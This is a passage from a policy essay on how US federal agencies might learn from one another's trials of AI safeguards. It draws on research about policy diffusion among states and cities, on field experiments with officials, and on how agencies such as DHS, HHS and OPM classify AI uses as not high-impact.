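How superiors judge performance also matters. Strumpf finds that rewarding the ambitious politician who ran the most successful trial leads to at least as many trials as before. Rewarding the one with the best results this year, whether or not they tried anything new, leads to fewer, because the familiar policy usually looks better in the short run. Agencies seem closer to the second system. OMB asks whether each safeguard exists, and auditors look for gaps, so an official who copies a standard form is safer than one who tests whether the form works.

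Trials also use staff time, which is probably the scarcest resource. An agency with a part-time Chief AI Officer and few AI specialists left may find that k exceeds anything it could gain.

### Reasons an agency might go first

Some agencies need safeguards that they can't copy from others. VA cannot wait for the housing department to find out how doctors should check an AI reading of a colonoscopy. In the model, a large h represents this difference in needs, and agencies that are far apart run their own trials. But the results are of little use to other agencies, so they would learn little from one another.

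Agencies also already exchange code and templates, and some publish their impact assessment forms, which is some evidence that they don't mind others copying them. But it is little evidence that they would pay for a trial run mainly to find something out. Such a trial is much more expensive than posting a form the agency had to write anyway, which costs almost nothing.

Waiting can also have drawbacks, which Callander and Harstad leave out because both districts choose at the same time. An agency already using a high-impact tool must have safeguards now, whether or not anyone has tested them. If it waits two years for another agency's result, that result may apply to a model the vendor no longer sells. Because results go out of date quickly, agencies have less reason to free ride, but each trial is also worth less.

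The models leave out two other things that matter for AI safeguards. First, a failed safeguard can leave applicants worse off than before, and they bear that loss whether or not the agency counts it. In Callander and Harstad's model, a district whose trial fails loses only k and goes without the improvement. Second, Strumpf, Cai and Treisman, and Callander and Harstad all assume that governments automatically see one another's results. They study whether governments will run trials but not whether they will admit to failures, and learning from others depends on both. ICE's unexplained retirement of its Hurricane Score gives some reason to doubt that agencies will admit to them.

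### Evidence on how officials respond

It is unclear from the American record whether agencies are waiting for one another, partly because the inventories don't show which of them have run trials. Even if agencies run few trials, they may have reasons other than free riding. The IRS, for example, seems to have neglected its testing records for lack of time or interest, not because it planned to copy another agency.

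How agencies respond to a successful trial elsewhere can help show why they waited. Agencies that were free riding would quickly adopt the result they had been waiting for, while those that lacked staff or feared blame would often ignore it. The reason matters for policy because paying for trials would help with free riding and staff shortages but would do little about fear of blame.

Wang and Yang studied appointed officials in China, whose superiors decide their promotions, and found that the leaders with the best prospects took part in the most experiments. This fits Kotsogiannis and Schwager's idea that ambition can overcome free riding, but these leaders were responding to a central government that wanted experiments and noticed who ran them. American officials have no comparable reason to test AI safeguards.

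## How policies have spread among the American states

Even when an agency runs a trial, the result helps people elsewhere only if officials at other agencies act on it. This is the fourth premise. Political scientists have studied a closely related question since the 1960s by tracing how laws spread among states and among cities. They have shown many times that policies spread, but have found it much harder to show that policies spread because they worked.

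### Four reasons to adopt another government's policy

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four reasons why one city's law might affect another's.

- **Learning.** Officials judge that a law succeeded elsewhere. A council sees that restaurants in other towns kept their customers after a smoking ban, and passes its own.
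- **Competition.** Officials worry about the economic effects of what their neighbors do. A council puts off a ban because smokers could drive to a restaurant in the next town.
- **Imitation.** Officials copy another government because they want to resemble it. A small city passes a ban because the big city nearby has one, without much thought about the effects.
- **Coercion.** A higher level of government forces or pushes the choice. Washington got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money.

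Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping your hand off a hot stove after seeing someone else get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

Learning, competition and imitation can look the same, because each makes a city more likely to act once others have. Shipan and Volden therefore measured each one separately and included all three in one statistical model, along with city characteristics such as size, income and education. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

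| Mechanism | Measure | Change in a city's odds of passing the law in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's people who live in cities with the law | 38% higher for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the law, relative to the city's own | 3% lower for each such neighbor of equal size |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city has the law | 58% higher |
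| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law | 29% lower |
| Coercion | Whether the state restricts local laws | 94% lower |

In an average year, a city without one of these laws had about a 1.5 percent chance of passing it, so a 58 percent rise in the odds brings the chance to a little over 2 percent. When Shipan and Volden looked at imitation alone, a law in the nearest bigger city seemed to triple the odds of adoption. Most of that effect disappeared once they accounted for the other mechanisms, mainly learning, which suggests that studies of a single mechanism can badly overstate its effect.

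The effect of imitation also faded faster, falling by almost half within two years of the bigger city's action, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more and imitated less. A bigger neighbor's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 people and by 34 percent in a city of 500,000. If agencies behave like cities, a small one such as the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency would be more likely to copy a larger agency's form unchanged, and a large one would be more likely to look at how several forms had worked.

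The study's weak point is its measure of learning, which captures how much opportunity officials had to learn, not whether they looked at any results. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that cities rarely repealed their antismoking laws and that health researchers found the laws reduced smoking without hurting restaurants. But the measure would also rise if cities passed a useless law because it was popular. Applied to agencies, it would count twenty agencies copying an untested impact assessment form as learning.

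In the results on coercion, a state law made local laws less likely even when it left cities free to go further, perhaps because councils thought their residents already had enough protection. OMB's minimum practices leave agencies free to do more too, but many may do only what is required. Shipan and Volden also cite North Carolina, which barred new local smoking rules but gave local governments three months to pass their own first. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 before. Few of them can have learned much from a neighbor's results so quickly.

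### Adopting the same policy independently

A fifth possibility is that the states did not influence one another. Suppose deaths from prescription drugs rise across the country, and states start to monitor prescriptions one after another, the worst-hit first. On a map, the policy would appear to spread even if each governor looked only at their own state's figures.

Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter used a formal model of learning in 2008 to argue that similar governments can end up with the same policy without learning from each other. Gilardi (2010) quotes their conclusion that "systematic evidence that governments learn from one another has been limited". He thinks this may be too pessimistic, but agrees that learning has been hard to identify.

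*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) shows that a popular statistical method can make the problem worse. The method pairs each state with every other state and records, year by year, whether the first state adopted something the second already had. Suppose Kentucky is the first state to monitor prescriptions. Every state that acts later becomes more like Kentucky, so the method counts it as copying Kentucky, even if its officials never considered Kentucky's policy. States that have not acted can't be copied. Any trait that Kentucky happens to have, such as a high death rate, will therefore seem to attract imitators.

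Boehmke's remedy is to leave out pairs of states that already have the same policy, because the first state has no opportunity to copy the second. In simulations, where he knew the true answer, this gave much more accurate results.

### Copying success in children's health insurance

The best-known evidence that states copy what works is Volden's 2006 study of the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in low-income families. The federal government helps pay for the program, and each state designs its own plan. This is a little like M-25-21, which sets a national purpose and lets agencies choose how to meet it.

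*Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008) describes Volden's method. He broke each plan into six components, such as the income limit, the waiting period before a child could enroll, and whether the state ran the plan through Medicaid, the main public insurance program for people with low incomes. He compared states in pairs and counted one as emulating the other when it adopted a feature the other had the year before. This happened in 10.4 percent of his observations.

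A state with few poor families might insure nearly all of its children even with a mediocre plan. Volden therefore estimated the result each state should expect given its circumstances and counted a state as successful if it did better than that.

He found that states were more likely to move toward states that resembled them in politics, population and budget, and toward successful ones. Gilardi and Füglister describe following successful states as a quite rational form of learning. They think Boehmke's objection is weaker here, because states were changing many features in different directions rather than all moving toward one new policy.

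Officials may still have copied a successful state for some reason other than its success, such as its reputation. They may also have copied the wrong feature. For example, a state could owe its success to a good enrollment campaign, while its imitators adopted its rules on fees. Even so, Volden's study is much better evidence than a map of adoptions, because his measure of success did not depend on how many states had copied the plan. A researcher could not repeat the study on AI safeguards, because nobody counts wrongful AI-assisted decisions at every agency the way surveys count uninsured children in every state.

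Even a good measure of success depends on agreement about what success is. Gilardi and Füglister applied the same method to health insurance subsidies in Switzerland's cantons, and counted a canton as successful if it paid beneficiaries more than expected given its circumstances. By that standard, Vaud did well in 2000 and Geneva did badly. But they concede that not all cantons were trying to be generous.

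Governments that learn should also drop policies that fail. Gilardi (2016) writes that researchers have naturally concentrated on adoption but can study abandonment in the same way, as Volden did in 2016. Repeals of state laws are rare, and Shipan and Volden read the scarcity of repeals in their own field as a sign of success. It could also mean that governments seldom go back to check whether a policy worked. OMB's quick replacement of M-24-10 shows that repeal is not always a response to failure.

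### What predicted the spread of 602 laws

The evidence on children's health insurance covers one program over a few years. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state laws between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from bicycle helmets to voter identification. They took 549 of the laws from a database compiled by political scientists and the other 53 from economists' working papers evaluating state policies.

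For each state that had not yet passed a law, DellaVigna and Kim looked at whether similar states had. They measured similarity in four ways:

- distance
- an index of population, income, urban residents, and jobs in farming and manufacturing
- the Republican share of the vote in the last two presidential elections
- party control of the state government, which is "unified" if one party has the governor and both legislative chambers, and otherwise divided

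For the first three, they compared each state with the most similar third of the other states. For the last, they compared it with all states under the same kind of control.

They then scored how far adoption among the similar states departed from chance. If 16 states have a law, chance alone would put about five of them among a given state's 15 nearest neighbors. If exactly five of those neighbors have the law, the score is 0.01, which means they have adopted it at about the same rate as other states. If ten have it, the score is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. A score near −1 means that far fewer neighbors have adopted the law than chance would predict. Because all four kinds of similarity use this scale, DellaVigna and Kim could compare how well each one predicts adoption.

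| Similarity to states that have the law | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control, for unified governments | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The numbers are coefficients from a logit model, which predicts the odds of adoption in a given year. A coefficient of 0.64 means that the odds are multiplied by about 1.9 when the score rises from 0 to 1. A law that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of passing that year would then have about a 9 percent chance.

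DellaVigna and Kim conclude that geography best predicted how policies spread until 2000, and that party has done so since. Their evidence for party is strong, since party control and vote share both became much better predictors than they had been in earlier decades. The evidence for geography is weaker, because distance had a clear lead only in the 1970s, and in the other early decades the gaps between the leading predictors are within the margin of error. Distance did not become a weaker predictor after 2000, but party control overtook it.

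The older pattern does not show that states used to learn from one another. Neighboring states share information, but they also compete and have similar problems, and DellaVigna and Kim say they cannot easily separate these explanations with their data.

They also tested whether richer and larger states invent more policies, as one would expect if invention takes money and staff. They counted a state as an innovator if it passed a law in the first year that any state did. Neither population nor income predicted innovation, but more urban states innovated more. California ranked first and Connecticut near the top, with Texas and Florida in the middle. Since 1990, states that vote more Republican have been more likely to introduce laws that later spread among Republican states, and states that vote more Democratic have been more likely to introduce laws that later spread among Democratic states.

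This seems to weaken the argument that safeguards depend on capacity. But a legislature can pass a law whatever the size of its budget, while an agency needs staff to carry it out well, for example to recheck 4,600 files.

Laws have also spread faster since 2000. More of them now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reaches more than 20 has not changed. Many laws seem to move quickly through politically similar states and then stop.

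### Medicaid in 1966 and 2014

Medicaid shows the change most clearly. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent after that. States could join from 2014, and the Republican share of a state's vote predicted very accurately when the state joined. The states that did not join had more residents who would have benefited.

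When Medicaid began in 1966, the federal government made states a less generous offer, paying between 50 and 83 percent of the program's costs. Yet 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. DellaVigna and Kim found the same for food stamps in the 1960s and 1970s. Counties with more vulnerable people started earlier, but voting patterns made no difference to the timing.

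In this comparison, a state's need for the program no longer predicted whether it adopted it. States may still have been following their voters, who may oppose the program even where many people are uninsured.

### Could shared preferences explain the party effect?

The main objection to reading these results as partisanship is that states under the same party may adopt the same laws because their voters want the same things. Each state would then be responding to its own residents, and the party of its government would only reflect their opinions.

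To test this, DellaVigna and Kim used two long-running national surveys to measure how similar voters' policy views were in each pair of states. They added an index of other measures of public opinion, and migration between states as a rough stand-in for the flow of information. With all of these in the model, the coefficient on vote share since 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, so shared opinions explain part of the political pattern. The coefficient on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55.

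They also studied the 118 times between 1990 and 2020 when a party gained full control of a state that had a divided government. Over the next four years, these states became about 2 percentage points more likely, in any given year, to adopt a law that fit the new governing party than one that fit its opponents. That is a big change, because the usual chance of adoption is about 5 percent. The effect began in the first year. Control made no difference to laws that leaned toward neither party, and there was no effect in the 141 changes between 1950 and 1989.

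Parties probably have an influence of their own. If voter opinion were the real cause, controlling for even a rough measure of it should have shrunk the party coefficient by more than 0.03. The evidence has limits, though. An election that gives one party full control may partly reflect a change in what voters want, surveys are imprecise, and 15 states had too few respondents to include.

Partisan spread does not rule out learning, because Republican officials may learn mainly from other Republican states and Democrats from Democratic ones. DellaVigna and Kim do not know how a given law spread, but they mention lobbyists, party rules and organizations that hand out ready-made bills as possible routes. A legislator who copies a ready-made bill may or may not have good evidence for it.

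### How often evidence of success seems to matter

None of this work shows what percentage of adoptions followed evidence of success. DellaVigna and Kim caution that most of their findings are descriptive, that their data do not include the text of the laws, and that they do not know how effective most of the laws were.

Effectiveness could be checked only for laws that economists had evaluated. Since 2000, the coefficient on party control has been 0.59 for laws with good effects and 0.62 for laws with bad, mixed or no effects, so party control was associated with adoption about as strongly for effective laws as for the others. This comparison covers only 37 laws and does not show whether the effective ones spread further. Many of the evaluations also came too late to guide adoption. On average, the first state adopted one of these laws in 1987 and the last in 2007, while the working papers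 evaluating them date from 2012 to 2021.

Evidence of success probably drives a minority of adoptions. It is most likely to matter in cases like children's health insurance, where states were doing the same task, could choose among similar options, and had an outcome that outsiders could measure. Shipan and Volden's results suggest that larger governments make better use of such evidence. Officials who have no outcome to look at must go by a law's popularity, its sponsor or its party. Researchers can test the role of evidence more directly by giving it to officials in field experiments and seeing whether they act on it.

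Agencies meet the first of these conditions for shared tasks such as hiring, and M-25-21 gives them a common list of practices that they can vary, but they lack the measured outcome.

### What party means when agencies share a president

If agencies followed the pattern of the states, a safeguard that one adopted should spread easily to the rest, because they all serve the same president. But it might spread because the White House wanted it to. Gilardi's 2016 list of the mechanisms that scholars agree on includes learning, competition and imitation but not coercion, which is the first explanation to consider for agencies. If twenty agencies adopted the same control in one spring, the most likely reason would be an OMB memorandum.

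Among agencies, party influence is more likely to appear when the presidency changes hands. For example, the Biden administration required agencies to check whether AI works worse for some demographic groups, and the Trump administration dropped the requirement. If safeguards follow the same pattern as state laws, those associated with one party will come and go with presidents, whatever their results. Controls not associated with either party, such as having caseworkers judge a file before they see the AI's score, might survive, just as a change of party control made no difference to neutral state laws.

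A safeguard can also become partisan. DellaVigna and Kim found that politics did not predict how states adopted vaccination rules from 1980 onward, but party control strongly predicted their COVID-19 rules.

A change of president therefore offers a useful test. If an agency still reviews each risky use of AI every year now that OMB no longer requires it, that is better evidence that its officials find the reviews useful than anything it did under the requirement. The agency could be acting out of habit, though, unless it can point to problems the reviews have caught.

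## When officials adopt a practice that worked elsewhere

An experiment can separate the effect of evidence from other reasons officials copy a policy, such as party or reputation. Researchers randomly choose which officials hear that a practice worked, then check whether those officials adopt it more often than the rest.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, an association that trains and advises local governments. The first tested whether officials wanted research findings, and involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities.

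Each official guessed how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then picked a study of such a program at random, told the official where it took place and how many people it covered, and asked how many tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States the official would give up to see the result. On average, officials offered tickets worth about $36. They offered more for larger studies, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's.

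Officials who saw a result generally moved their guess toward it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. They did not give more weight to findings that confirmed their views, or to good news over bad. Earlier work by Vivalt and Coville, however, found that officials responded more to good news. The Brazilian officials were also spending lottery tickets rather than public money, and the researchers asked for their new guesses within minutes.

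The second experiment tested whether findings change policy. It included 1,818 mayors who attended the association's 2016 convention for newly elected and reelected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained that several studies had found that such letters increase tax payments, showed a sample letter and handed out a summary. The other 937 mayors received no invitation.

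When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points. Only 38 percent of invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised it by roughly four points. The data are consistent with an attendance effect anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

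The session made beliefs about the letters more accurate, even among tax officials who did not attend. But Hjort and colleagues admit that they might have had the same effect by recommending the letters without mentioning any research. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that officials act on what they are told than that they act on proof. If a recommendation alone works as well, an untested safeguard could spread as easily as a tested one.

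### Cities that ignored their own results

Officials who have run a trial themselves know its result, so if they don't act on it, the reason must be something other than not knowing it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 American cities that ran 73 randomized trials of their messages to residents between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organization that applies behavioral science to public services. A city might, for example, send some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 percent.

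The cities were unusually well placed to use the results. Their staff had helped design the messages, lawyers and managers had approved them, and the Behavioural Insights Team had explained the findings in a short report and a presentation. Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers asked each department whether it had used a tested version after the trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent.

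| Comparison | Adopted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant improvement | No: 25% | Yes: 30% |
| Size of the improvement | Smallest third: 17% | Largest third: 38% |
| City population | Smaller: 22% | Larger: 32% |
| City employees who worked on the trial | All had left: 19% | At least one remained: 33% |
| Message | New: 12% | Already in use: 67% |

Only the last gap is statistically significant. Cities kept a new version of a message they were already sending in 14 of 21 cases, but kept a message introduced by the trial in only 6 of 52. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, officials and other forecasters to predict this gap. On average they predicted 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

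Organizational inertia is the most likely reason that cities adopt better wording more often for messages they already send than for new ones. If a city already sends a yearly letter, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little extra effort. After a trial of a new letter, nobody has that job. When cities did not adopt a new message after its trial, they sent nothing. Printing costs do not explain the difference in adoption, because it was about the same for email and other online messages.

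Evidence seemed to affect what cities kept mainly when they were already sending a similar message. When cities tested improved versions of existing messages, they kept 9 of the 10 that had clearly worked and 5 of the other 11. But the published percentages imply that they kept only about one of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked.

These numbers are small, and the researchers could not randomly assign which trials would use an existing message. Departments that already write to residents may be better run in ways that are hard to measure. However, the gap was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city and accounted for subject, type of message and staff seniority.

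DellaVigna and colleagues also asked two groups of officials what would help them adopt successful messages. One group worked for cities that had not used a good result, and the other consisted of 45 officials from other cities. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers highest, and ranked stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One official explained that if a manager doesn't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list". The cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every version that helped.

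Signs of the same pattern appear elsewhere. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data, the session appeared to persuade municipalities that already sent a letter much more often than those that did not, although another model fits the data about as well. They also cite research on projects funded by the US Agency for International Development. Projects that used existing distribution channels were three times more likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper.

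The cities were deciding whether to use their own results. An agency that reads about another agency's trial has less reason to trust the finding and probably employs nobody who worked on the trial, so it would probably use such results even less often.

### Whom officials listen to

State laws now spread mainly between states under the same party. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) tested whether officials' political views affect their interest in policies from elsewhere. In national surveys of American municipal officials, they described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and asked whether the officials wanted to learn more. Conservative officials were less interested than liberal officials in these policies, which involved more government intervention.

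Butler and colleagues randomly varied whether they described a policy as a success or a failure, and whether they said that Republicans or Democrats had adopted it. Conservatives who read that a policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had tried it, became as interested as liberals who had received neither piece of information. About two-thirds of these conservatives wanted to learn more. So evidence of success can make officials willing to consider a policy despite an ideological objection. But asking for more information in a survey takes little effort, and the officials did not have to adopt anything.

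In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (2024), García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues measured what officials did in 5,678 Spanish municipalities with an interest in tourism. They sent a message to all the local governments except those in a control group. The message described an earlier experiment in which adding photographs and information to towns' Wikipedia pages had increased overnight stays by 9 percent, and recommended similar edits.

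Every contacted municipality got the same information, but the researchers chose the source at random:

- a think tank that shared the politics of the local government
- a think tank from the other side
- a professor at the London School of Economics, with no obvious political leaning
- a newspaper that shared the local government's politics
- a newspaper from the other side

Coders who did not know which group a municipality was in checked its Wikipedia page for the recommended edits over the next seven months. Municipalities were over 65 percent more likely than the control group to make the edits when the source shared the local government's politics. A source with opposing politics had no clear effect. The professor's effect was nearly half as large as that of a politically aligned think tank, but too uncertain to distinguish from either that effect or zero. Across all sources, the increase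 was 38 percent, which could be due to chance.

Since editing a Wikipedia page isn't a partisan matter, the officials must have been reacting to the sender. They opened the full information equally often whoever had sent it, so they weren't avoiding sources from the other side. A separate survey experiment with 1,600 policymakers suggests that the officials believed those sources less. In that experiment, policymakers who heard from an opposing think tank that a policy had harmful effects changed their minds much less than those who heard it from a friendly or neutral one.

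Agencies share a president, but the politics of whoever supplies the evidence could still affect whether officials adopt a practice when that evidence comes from an advocacy group or from a trial that an earlier administration ran.

Similarity only partly predicts which governments officials learn from. *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?* (Pereira and Butler 2018) cites evidence that officials more often adopt policies from governments they have more in common with. But in the field experiments in *Studying policy diffusion at the individual level* (Butler, De Vries and Solaz 2019), local officials were no more likely to seek information about policies from their own country than from abroad. The survey of American mayors in *City Learning* found that they sometimes look past similar or nearby cities to respected ones with a lot of capacity. Agencies could likewise look to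 VA even when a smaller agency has run a more relevant trial.

### Evidence and federal employees

Much less is known about civil servants in national agencies. In 2021, a GSA team ran an experiment with 191 federal employees from 22 agencies whose jobs included producing evidence, interpreting it or making funding decisions. The team reported the results in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, and Toma and Bell (2024) is the later published version, titled *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*.

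The employees read about imaginary government programs and gave the highest price they thought each was worth. The team randomly varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted and what kind of outcome it improved. When a program's impact doubled, the employees' valuation rose by only 33 percent on average. They responded more to how long the effects lasted than to how many people benefited.

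Showing two programs side by side made employees 79 percent more responsive to impact, and converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected made them 60 percent more responsive. This suggests that employees responded less without these aids partly because they found the programs hard to compare. But only 13 percent of the people the team contacted took part, and they were probably more interested in evidence than most.

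In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List found that policymakers had been too optimistic about a widely used program but revised their views when a large field experiment showed that it did not work. Neither this finding nor the GSA experiment shows that an agency changed what it does, however. The best evidence of adoption comes from mayors and city departments.

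Agencies may also be less likely than the mayors at the convention to hear about results. The Government Executive commentary *The federal government has a major blind spot* (2026) argues that the government spends remarkably little on evaluation and even less on getting findings to people who can act on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking* reports that the government has canceled evaluation contracts and eliminated jobs focused on data and evidence. Some of the people who lost those jobs would have told other agencies what had worked.

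### Five conditions for spread

The experiments suggest five conditions that make a successful practice more likely to spread.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Visible results | Informing mayors increased adoption in Brazil, but US cities often ignored good results of their own | Moderate; hearing about a practice may matter more than how strong the proof is |
| Similar adopters | State laws spread between similar states, but Brazilian mayors and other local officials often valued distant examples as much | Mixed |
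| Low cost of change | Nearly every practice in these experiments was cheap | Plausible, but hardly tested |
| Fit with existing routines | US cities kept 67% of changes to existing messages and 12% of new messages | The strongest, though not from a randomized comparison |
| A trusted messenger | In Spain, only sources that shared officials' politics had a clear effect on adoption | Good for political trust; little evidence on professional reputation |

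The evidence that low cost encourages officials to adopt a practice is weak because researchers deliberately choose cheap practices, which officials can adopt quickly. To find out how much cost matters, researchers would have to offer similar officials cheap and expensive practices that work equally well.

The practices also had obvious benefits for the governments that adopted them. A reminder letter brings in taxes, and a better Wikipedia page brings in tourists. AI safeguards cost more, and agencies rarely notice when they work, so adoption rates for safeguards would probably be lower than in these experiments.

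### An appeals process as a test case

Suppose the housing agency from the earlier example has improved its appeals process. Its rejection letters now state that an AI tool scored the application and explain how to ask for a review. A second caseworker then judges the file without seeing the score. A benefits agency with a similar tool considers copying this process.

How easily the second agency can adopt the practice depends largely on what it already does. If it sends rejection letters and hears appeals, it can extend that process, as M-25-21 allows, by adding a paragraph to the letter and hiding the score from its reviewers. If it has no process, it has to find reviewers, set deadlines and pay for the work every year. A city that has tested a new letter but has nobody to keep sending it faces a similar problem.

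Even an agency with a process might copy only the letter, because that is the easiest part to copy. Applicants would then know they could appeal, but the reviewer might still see the score and defer to it.

The results of an appeals process are also hard to interpret. Suppose two agencies each reject 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and a review takes an hour.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
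| People who appeal | 100 | 400 |
| Rejections that reviewers correctly reverse | 15 | 32 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 15% | 8% |
| Share of wrongful rejections corrected | 38% | 80% |
| Hours of review for each correction | 6.7 | 12.5 |

An official who compared appeal success rates would prefer Agency A's process, although Agency B's corrects more than twice as many mistakes. Agency B's letter may be clearer, so more people appeal, including many whom the agency rejected correctly. To learn what share of their mistakes they correct, the agencies would have to recheck a sample of all their rejections, which OMB does not ask them to do.

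The GSA experiment suggests that if the agencies collected these figures, officials would use them better in a side-by-side table like this one, with the cost per correction. An official might still reasonably choose Agency A's process, since Agency B's costs almost twice as much per correction, but would know how many wrongly rejected people the cheaper process leaves without help.

The agency pays for the reviewers and for each additional benefit it grants after a successful appeal, while the gain goes to applicants. An agency might decline to copy a successful appeals process even if the evidence were free, so free riding isn't the problem here. Good evidence would probably persuade agencies that already want to catch their mistakes, but it gives others little reason to start.

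The Chief AI Officer Council, whose job includes promoting shared templates, could pass on the result. Its members know one another and work for the same administration, so they are more likely to trust a result from the Council than the same result from a group suing their department. The Council could send the wording of the letter, the instructions for reviewers and the figures together, which would make the change easier to fit into existing work.

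The city officials most wanted priority from above, and OMB could provide it. It could, for example, ask every agency that uses AI in benefit decisions to consider the tested process within six months, and to adopt it or publish a reason for declining. Agencies would still decide for themselves, and their reasons would help show whether cost, law or doubts about the evidence had stopped them from adopting it.

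## Which AI safeguards have spread so far

If agencies learn from one another, at least one AI safeguard should have spread by now because it worked somewhere. Several practices have spread since agencies came under common AI rules in 2024, but the clearest example is a reason for leaving safeguards out.

### Human review as a reason for exemption

In December 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 158 active uses of AI and labeled 39 of them as affecting rights or safety. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, the department seemed to have exempted many of the others because an employee reviews the AI's output. That reason depends on OMB's phrase "principal basis", which was already in M-24-10.

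CBP, for example, has a system that detects people, animals and vehicles at the border. The department decided that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before acting. Just Security objected that the system's whole purpose is to start a process in which agents find and detain people. It also argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one.

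Many agencies used the same reasoning in their 2025 inventories. HHS exempted 13 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* None of the four uses HHS flagged in 2024 was still flagged in 2025, although one may no longer be on the list.

One of the four is a Palantir tool for the office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children. It checks information border officials send about parents separated from their children. HHS called the tool safety-impacting in 2024 but exempted it a year later, saying it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" from scanned notices.

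Another tool processes the hundreds of reports that arrive each day about the safety of children who have left the office's care. In 2024 HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which reports staff should handle first. Its 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a different title and doesn't mention priorities. HHS exempted this tool for much the same reason as the Palantir tool. The lower label is easier to defend if HHS dropped the ranking, but if it changed only the description, staff could still overlook an urgent report because of a ranking that nobody had to test.

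HHS and Homeland Security both wrote that a tool's output was not a principal basis for decisions with "legal, material, binding, or significant" effects. Both took those words from OMB's definition, so the similarity does not show that one department copied the other. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the phrase as a workaround, much as Homeland Security had. He noted that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long.

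The agencies probably reached this reading separately, working from the same text and with the same incentive to save work through an exemption. OMB required them only to write down why the output was not a principal basis, not to show that their reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

### The August 2026 memo on hiring

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave every agency a more careful version of this reading. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) warns that agencies may be making hiring slower and worse by failing to adopt AI, then reviews the common uses one by one and finds that most are generally not high-impact.

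OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, as M-25-21 also makes clear. Whether a use is exempt depends on what "in fact supplies the justification".

On this view, AI can summarize résumés, propose which applicants to reject, and even score and rank them without the use counting as high-impact. But OPM requires agencies to treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output, or if nobody can trace a score back to the applicant's answers and the agency's scoring plan.

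OPM's chief information officer, Starr, explained the motive in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. He blamed incentives, since a human resources employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from the faster hiring. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, and its target is 80.

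The same blame avoidance also discourages officials from testing safeguards, and OPM has eased it only for those who adopt AI. An official who tests a safeguard and finds wrongful rejections gets no similar protection.

The label makes a considerable difference to applicants.

| | High-impact use under M-25-21 | Other screening uses under OPM's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A test before deployment that reflects real-world results | Sampling and quality checks "sufficient to support the official's reliance" |
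| Assessment | A written impact assessment with an independent reviewer | A written determination sent to the Chief AI Officer |
| Monitoring | Continued monitoring for harmful effects | Periodic checks on veterans' preference, accessibility, data protection and records |
| Appeals | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whatever routes for reconsideration already exist |

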